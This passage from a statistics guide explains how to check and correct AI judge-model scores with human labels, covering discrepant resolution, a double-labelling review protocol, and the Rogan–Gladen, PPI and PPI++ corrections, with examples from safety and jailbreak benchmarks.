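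Medical statisticians call this practice discrepant resolution, and the FDA advises against using it to estimate accuracy. In its example, a new test and an imperfect older one agree on 211 of 220 people, or 95.9%. A definitive test of the other nine shows that the new test was right about eight of them. Correcting the older test's results for those eight raises the agreement to 219 of 220, or 99.5%. But both tests were wrong about seven of the 211 people they agreed on, so the new test's real accuracy is 96.4%.

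Agreement calculated this way can only rise, because rechecking can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by coin flip would raise agreement. It says that unbiased estimates require also running the definitive test on at least some of the cases where the first two tests agree.

The labelling in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of the problem. Five security testers from the research organisation FAR.AI labelled responses to check whether an automatic scorer could tell when a model had given real help with a dangerous request. They first labelled the same ten examples, discussed their differences and refined the instructions. They then divided 600 responses among themselves. A second person also labelled 20% of the sample, and kappa between the two sets of labels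 was 0.80.

The scorer and the first labels agreed on 516 of the 600 responses, or 86%. Reviewers then relabelled the other 84 from the request and response alone, without knowing the scorer's verdict, the earlier label or the kind of disagreement. They changed 18 labels, which raised agreement to 534, or 89%. The other 516 responses kept their first labels.

The second review of the 84 responses was a good check because the earlier verdicts were hidden. Among 100 responses from GPT-5.5, the first labellers had marked five as real help, and the scorer had marked none of those five. The second review reversed all five human labels. When real help is this rare, a few human errors can outnumber the genuine cases.

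The number of errors remaining among the 516 is unknown, but the double labels allow a rough estimate. If the double-labelled responses had the same mix as the whole sample, a kappa of 0.80 means that the two people disagreed on about one response in ten. If they were equally careful and made mistakes independently, each would be wrong on about 5% of responses, or about 31 of the 600. The second pass found 18, which leaves about 13 shared errors and puts the scorer's accuracy closer to 87% than 89%. With only about 120 double labels, the number of shared errors could plausibly be between zero and more than 30.

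Timm and colleagues could have run a better check with the labels they already had. About 100 of the second labels were probably for responses where the scorer and the first label agreed, but the team used them only to measure agreement between people. Resolving the cases among these where the two human labels differed would have exposed some of the errors shared by the scorer and the first label.

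### A review protocol

The following steps avoid most of these problems.

1. Write the labelling rule before anyone sees the results, including how to treat partial answers and refusals. Have all the reviewers try it on the same few responses, revise it, and leave those responses out of the final sample. If the rule changes later, relabel everything that reviewers labelled under the old one.
2. Select the flagged responses and a random sample of the rest. Record how likely each response was to be selected, because the calculations in the next section need it.
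3. Hide the model's name and the scorer's verdict, and shuffle the responses. A model's style may still give it away, but reviewers should not have a label telling them which responses come from their own company's product.
4. Have two people label each response without consulting each other, and keep both labels. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a medical imaging study, kept only the labels its two readers had agreed on together, and so could not calculate how often they had disagreed.
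5. Give disputes to a third person, who first labels the response independently and then reads the other two reviewers' reasons. Reading the reasons matters because one reviewer may have found a sentence that the others missed.
6. Use an "unresolved" label when the third person can't settle the dispute or finds more than one label defensible. Don't discard these responses, but report the range of scores they allow, as with the ambiguous responses in the previous section.
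7. Compare the labels with the scorer's marks only when the labels are final. If the comparison prompts a recheck, mix in a random selection of agreements, so that reviewers can't assume every response in front of them is disputed.
8. Publish the agreement between reviewers before anyone settled the disputes, separately for passes and fails, along with the number of unresolved responses. Also publish how many labels changed in any recheck, and in which direction.

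The last item lets readers judge how much the review depended on revised labels. Of the 18 labels that changed in the *AI Security Leaderboard* check, 16 went from "real help" to "no real help" and two went the other way, so the first labellers had mostly overestimated harm.

### What the protocol costs

Suppose the evaluator selects 300 responses, each label takes three minutes, and reviewers mislabel 5%. Labelling each response once takes 15 hours and leaves about 15 errors. Having two people label each response and a third settle disagreements takes about 31 hours. This leaves about two errors if the reviewers' mistakes are independent, but about eight if the first two reviewers share half their mistakes. A second label is therefore more worthwhile when errors come from carelessness than when a misleading response or a vague rule leads reviewers to make the same mistake.

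Long records take much more time to review. The coding records in the study by Peng and colleagues averaged 49,400 tokens, which would take about two and a half hours to read as ordinary text. Giving 300 such records two labels each would take about 1,500 hours. An evaluator could review fewer records, or have a second person label only a random fifth of them, as in the *AI Security Leaderboard* check. A model could also flag the relevant passages, but a reviewer who reads only those will miss whatever the model missed.

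The full protocol isn't always necessary. If two models are 20 points apart and a random check suggests that the scorer is wrong on 3% of each model's responses, better labels won't change the order, and one careful reader may be enough. Errors at that rate could reverse the order if the models were only two points apart.

When money is short, the second label is usually the first thing to cut, since it roughly doubles the cost. Hiding the verdicts, shuffling the responses and saving every reviewer's original label cost almost nothing. Having people edit a model's labels is a poor way to save money, because the workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions took no less time than those who didn't.

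## Correcting a score with human labels

An evaluator can use a sample of human labels to estimate how often a scorer makes mistakes, and then correct the score for all the responses, including those nobody has read. The correction removes bias but adds uncertainty, because the error rates are only estimates. With a mediocre scorer, the corrected score can be less precise than the plain average of the human labels.

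### How scorer errors change a pass rate

Sensitivity is the share of correct responses that a scorer passes, and specificity is the share of incorrect responses that it fails. Suppose a judge model with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 marks 1,000 responses, of which 333 are correct. It passes about 300 of the correct responses and about 200 of the 667 incorrect ones, so the reported pass rate is 50%, although the true rate is 33%.

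The general relation adds the correct passes to the false passes:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

| True pass rate | Rate this judge reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |
| 100% | 90% |

This judge overrates models whose true pass rate is below 75% and underrates those above it. At 75%, its false passes and false fails cancel out, so the score is right even though 15% of the marks are wrong.

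The judge also shrinks differences between models. If one model's true pass rate is 10 points higher than another's, the reported gap is only 6 points. The true gap is multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 0.6 here. J is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the true labels.

### Reversing the distortion

Solving the relation for the true rate gives a correction that the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

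true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the judge above, this is (0.5 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 33%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to judge models. The evaluator needs responses with both a human label and a judge verdict to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If the judge passes 90 of 100 responses that people labelled correct and fails 70 of 100 that they labelled incorrect, the estimated sensitivity is 0.9 and the estimated specificity is 0.7.

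The same idea works for grades, using a table of how often the judge gives each possible grade to responses that deserve a particular grade. In a simulation with six grades, Lee and colleagues used a judge that avoided extremes. It gave the lowest grade to about 40 of 1,000 items when 50 deserved it, and the correction raised the estimate to 54. With six grades, there are many more error rates to estimate, so the evaluator needs enough human labels at every grade.

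### How uncertain the corrected score is

The corrected score depends on three estimates, each with its own random error. If R is the reported rate, T the corrected rate, n the number of judged responses, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of labelled correct and incorrect responses, Lee and colleagues give its variance as:

variance = [ R(1 − R)/n + (1 − T)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + T² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ] / J²

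With 1,000 judged responses and 100 labels of each kind, the 95% interval extends about 12 points either side of the corrected 33%. The usual interval extends only 3 points either side of the uncorrected 50%, but it is centered on the wrong pass rate. Lee and colleagues simulated this judge at 21 true pass rates. The uncorrected interval almost never contained the true rate, except near the rate where the judge's errors cancel, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

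Uncertainty about specificity contributes 73% of the variance in this example, and uncertainty about sensitivity 8%. The judged responses contribute under a fifth. Even unlimited new items would narrow the interval only from ±11.7 points to ±10.5, and rerunning the same items would do less. (The formula assumes one response per item. With several runs of each, n should not be the total number of responses, for the reasons given in the section on averaging.)

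### When a judge is worth using

An evaluator with 200 human labels could estimate the score from those labels alone, without the judge. If the labelled responses are a random sample, 33% of them will be correct on average, and the interval will be about ±6.5 points, little more than half the width of the corrected interval. Using the labels alone has an even larger advantage if the evaluator has to label responses at random to find 100 correct ones. At a true rate of 33%, that takes about 300 labels, which would give an interval of ±5.3 points without the judge.

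Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats human labels alone, assuming both methods use the same number of human labels and the judge can score unlimited responses. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.854 for the correction to do better, and even then it does so only within a certain range of true pass rates.

| Sensitivity and specificity | True pass rates at which the corrected judge wins |
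|---|---|
| 0.85 | None |
| 0.86 | 37% to 63% |
| 0.90 | 17% to 83% |
| 0.95 | 6% to 94% |

A judge with 0.9 and 0.7 never qualifies. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two responses, and none qualified, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini did qualify on AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences. A judge's error rates depend on the task, so a good result on one task does not justify using the same judge on another.

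Correction can also make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by their win rates on Chatbot Arena, using human labels for 10% of the comparisons, and repeated this on 100 random splits of the data. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores never gave the right order, while the corrected scores did in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw scores already gave the right order in 86% of splits, and correction lowered that to 46% because the noise from the small labelled sample outweighed the reduction in bias. When 40% of the comparisons were labelled, correction instead raised the figure from 61% to 75%.

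### Dividing labels between correct and incorrect responses

Since specificity contributes most of the variance in the example, labels for incorrect responses are worth more than labels for correct ones. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten of each, estimate the judge's error rates, and then divide the remaining labels by an approximate rule:

m₀ / m₁ = (1/R − 1) × √( (1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity) )

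Here the ratio is √3, or about 127 incorrect responses to 73 correct ones, which narrows the interval from ±11.7 points to ±10.9. A simple random sample of 200, with about 133 incorrect and 67 correct, would give an equally narrow interval. The rule is most useful when the evaluator already has labeled responses, because otherwise someone has to read each response to find out whether it is correct.

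### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the main alternative, prediction-powered inference (PPI), in 2023. It does not use sensitivity and specificity. It measures how far the judge's average is from the human average on a random labelled sample, and subtracts that difference from the judge's score.

Suppose the judge passes 50% of 1,000 responses. In a separate random sample of 200, the judge passes 110 (55%) and people pass 72 (36%), so the judge's pass rate is 19 points too high on the sample. PPI subtracts this difference from the original score, which gives 50 − 19 = 31%.

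A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human average and uses the judge only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample:

PPI++ estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled responses − judge's average on the labelled ones)

The judge passed a larger share of the labelled sample than of the other responses, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more good responses than usual. The human average should therefore be lowered slightly. The size of the reduction depends on λ, which the evaluator chooses to minimise the variance. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. For this judge the best value is about 0.44, so the estimate is 36 − 0.44 × 5, or about 34%.

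Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with a large random sample of labels, PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that PPI++ with the best λ is at least as precise as any standard method. The table applies their formulas to a true pass rate of 33%, with 200 random labels and 1,000 other judged responses.

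| Method | Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7 | Both 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.5 points | ±6.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±10.8 points | ±4.7 points |
| PPI | ±7.0 points | ±4.3 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.6 points | ±3.8 points |

The weaker judge is still useful with PPI++, where it makes 200 human labels as informative as about 273. The better judge makes them as informative as nearly 590. The requirement that a judge reach about 0.854 applies to the Rogan–Gladen correction, not to PPI++.

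The formulas describe large samples and fit small ones less well. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to judge three Chatbot Arena match-ups, with 41 to 49 human labels for each. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. The usual formula gives a width of 23 to 26 points for the human labels alone. The judges were poor at this task (J between 0.14 and 0.46), and there is no sign that they helped.

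### Labels that do not match the test responses

Both methods can give wrong results if the labelled responses are not a random sample of the ones under test. Evaluators often deliberately select doubtful responses for human review, as the previous section recommends, so they have to correct for that selection when they calculate the score.

In that section's example, reviewers read all 100 flagged responses and a random 100 of the other 900. They find 30 errors in the first group and three in the second. Each label in the second group stands for nine responses, so the total is 30 + 3 × 9 = 57 errors in 1,000, or 5.7%. Dividing 33 by 200 would give 16.5%, which is too high because flagged responses make up half the sample but only a tenth of the full set. Chen and colleagues give the general form of this weighting for PPI, dividing each labelled difference by the probability that the evaluator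 chose that response. Weighting can't correct for responses that had no chance of being chosen. For example, an evaluator who labels only the responses that the judge failed will calculate a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, however accurate the judge is.

PPI and PPI++ can give wrong estimates when the labels come from an older or separate set. Suppose 60% of the responses in the old set were correct, compared with 33% in the new one, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on both. The judge passed 66% of the old set, which was 6 points too many. PPI subtracts those 6 points from the judge's 50% pass rate on the new set and gives 44%. PPI++ does worse, at about 51%, because it starts from the old human average. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 33%, because it uses only the judge's two error rates, which have not changed. This is Lee and colleagues'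 main reason for preferring it despite its wider intervals.

Their argument assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, but these may change. If the new model writes more convincing wrong answers, specificity might fall from 0.7 to 0.6. The judge would then pass 57% of the responses, and a correction that still assumed 0.7 would give 44% instead of 33%. When error rates change because of something observable, such as response length, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating them separately for short and long responses, correcting each group's score and then averaging. This leaves fewer labels for each group, and it works only for causes the evaluator has thought of.

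Having people label a fresh random sample of the responses under test avoids both problems. PPI++ is the better choice with such a sample. Rogan–Gladen makes sense when the evaluator must reuse old labels and has good reason to think the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on the new responses.

### Scorer errors that differ between models

Evaluators are most tempted to reuse labels when comparing models, because one labelled set could be used for every model. Suppose models A and B are both right 40% of the time, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both. Its specificity is 0.7 for A and 0.8 for B, perhaps because A's wrong answers sound more confident. The judge then gives A a score of 54% and B a score of 48%. If the evaluator corrects both scores with error rates measured on A's responses, the results are 40% for A and 30% for B, so the correction widens the gap from 6 points to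 10 even though the models are equally accurate.

Applying the same correction to both models divides the reported gap between them by J, so it can never reverse their order. If the judge ranked them in the wrong order, the correction widens the gap in the wrong direction.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this in the biology questions of MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but both judges Fiedler tried were far worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The table gives the estimated gap (Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's) in points, with 95% intervals.

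| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Only PPI++ ranked the models correctly, but it overstated the gap by about 10 points with Mistral Large and 9 with Gemma 4 31B. With J near zero for one of the models, no method's estimate deserved much trust.

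Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model, with an interval for the difference, before sharing any labels. A clear difference rules out sharing, but sharing can be unsafe even without one. On the maths questions, the two models were practically equal and the intervals for the difference in J all included zero, yet the shared correction produced gaps of −8.9 and −5.7 points, with intervals that excluded zero.

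Small samples are unlikely to reveal differences large enough to matter. In the example of A and B, the difference between specificities of 0.7 and 0.8 created a 10-point error. With 100 labelled incorrect responses from each model, that difference is about 1.6 standard errors, so the evaluator would usually miss it. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 290 from each. An evaluator who can collect that many labels may as well use them to correct each model's score separately.

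### Error rates that contradict the score

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) reports its scorer's error rates, which few benchmarks do. The MLCommons consortium's benchmark measures how often models produce content that violates a safety standard, both on plain prompts and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. A group of judge models scores the responses. Compared with human labels, the group marked 16.4% of violating responses as safe and 37.9% of safe responses as violating.

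The second figure is a share of the safe responses, not of the flagged ones. If a violation counts as the positive result, the scorer's sensitivity is 0.836, its specificity is 0.621, and J is 0.457. The scorer would report a violation rate of 37.9% for a model that never produced a violation, 40% for a model with a true rate of 5%, and 47% for one with a true rate of 20%.

But the benchmark's actual results are much lower than that. Across all models, the reported violation rate was 11.08% on plain prompts and 18.65% under attack. Putting these into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives −59% and −42%, which is impossible. (Lee and colleagues' published code replaces negative estimates with 0%, so an evaluator who used it might not notice anything wrong.)

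The error rates measured on the labelled responses evidently do not apply to the benchmark's responses, probably because the two sets contain different mixes of safe responses. The labelled set had 859 responses to jailbreaks built from just 15 original prompts, while the full benchmark uses 264 original prompts. Clear refusals are easier to score correctly than stories that skirt a dangerous subject. If the scorer wrongly flags 1% of refusals and 50% of other safe responses, its false alarm rate is 38% when a quarter of the safe responses are refusals and 11% when four fifths are. The published error rates therefore can't be used to correct the published scores. Correcting them would require human labels for a random sample of the benchmark's own responses.

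Maple and colleagues say that the absolute rates are not precise estimates, but that the scorer was stable enough for relative grades. Each model's grade depends on its violation rate divided by that of a reference model, and they argue that this division removes part of the error common to both. If the scorer's error rates are the same for every model, the models stay in the correct order, but false alarms add a similar amount to both rates and pull the ratio towards 1. The table shows this effect for a model with four times the reference's true violation rate, keeping sensitivity at 0.836.

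| False alarm rate | Reference model | Tested model | Ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect scorer | 5.0% | 20.0% | 4.0 | Poor |
| 8% | 11.8% | 23.1% | 2.0 | Fair |
| 37.9% | 40.2% | 47.0% | 1.2 | Good |

If the scorer's error rates differ between models, even their ranking may be wrong. Two models with a true rate of 10% would get reported rates of 12.9% and 21.9% if the scorer's false alarm rate were 5% for one and 15% for the other, and the second would be placed one grade below the first. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the errors may vary with the model, the attack, and the length and format of the response. They have not measured how much, so the relative grades depend on an untested assumption that the error rates are similar across models. The comparison between plain prompts and jailbreaks has the same problem. If 8% of responses were violations in both conditions,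 but the false alarm rate rose from 3% to 10% under attack, the reported rate would rise by more than 6 points.

### Rare failures and bounds on the judge's errors

False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested judges on records of clinical work with planted faults. Only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct if 1% of actions were faulty, rising to 63% if 5% were faulty. Both figures imply that the judge is about 33 times as likely to flag a faulty action as a sound one, which would be excellent if faults were common.

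A judge with that ratio might catch 83% of faults and flag 2.5% of sound actions. If the true fault rate were 1%, it would flag 3.3% of all actions, and three quarters of those flags would be false. An evaluator who overestimated the false alarm rate by one percentage point would calculate a fault rate below zero. Estimating the false alarm rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,700 labelled sound actions.

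With few labels, an evaluator can make the estimate more stable by ruling out implausible error rates for the judge. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) look for the failure rate, sensitivity and false alarm rate that together make all the observed labels and verdicts most probable. Without restrictions, this method is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples. Shen and colleagues add a lower and an upper bound on each of the judge's error rates.

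The bounds can come from outside knowledge, but in the experiments they come from the human labels. Shen and colleagues calculate them the same way as the Bayesian interval for small evaluations, but keep the middle 75% of the distribution instead of 95%. If the judge caught 45 of 50 labelled failures, its sensitivity would have to lie between about 83% and 93%. The bounds narrow as more labels are collected.

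On two real datasets, one of toxic comments and one of unsafe chatbot responses, this method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, which is roughly the improvement that 10% more labels would give. Grouping the responses by the judge's confidence and using separate bounds for each group reduced the error by up to about 30%, and the gains were largest when labels were scarcest.

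If the bounds are wrong, they can bias the estimate. Suppose an evaluator of the clinical judge caps the false alarm rate at 2% when it is really 2.5%. With few human labels and a very large number of verdicts, the estimated fault rate would be about 1.6% instead of 1%, and more verdicts would not correct it. Shen and colleagues show that when 1% of responses are failures, a small error in the assumed false alarm rate shifts the estimate 99 times as much as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity. They also use the same labels to set the bounds and to make the estimate, which worked in the experiments but is not covered by their proofs.

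### Errors in the human labels

All of these methods treat the human labels as the truth, so they correct the score towards what the reviewers would have said. If reviewers mislabel 5% of responses at random, a true pass rate of 33.3% becomes 35% in their labels, and with enough labels both PPI and Rogan–Gladen will converge to 35%. The error is proportionally larger when failures are rare. If 1% of responses are real failures and reviewers wrongly call 2% of the others failures, the corrected failure rate will be about 3%.

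Letting reviewers see the judge's verdicts before they label responses makes the correction less accurate. In the main example, the judge reports a pass rate of 50% when the true rate is 33%. If reviewers accept half of the judge's mistakes, their labels will give a pass rate of about 42%, and the corrected score will be about 42% too. The interval doesn't account for this error, because it covers only the chance involved in choosing which responses to label.

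Ambiguous responses are a separate problem because they leave no single true rate to recover. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a fixed way to settle disagreements. If reviewers leave some labels unresolved, the evaluator can run the correction twice, counting those responses first as fails and then as passes, and report both results.
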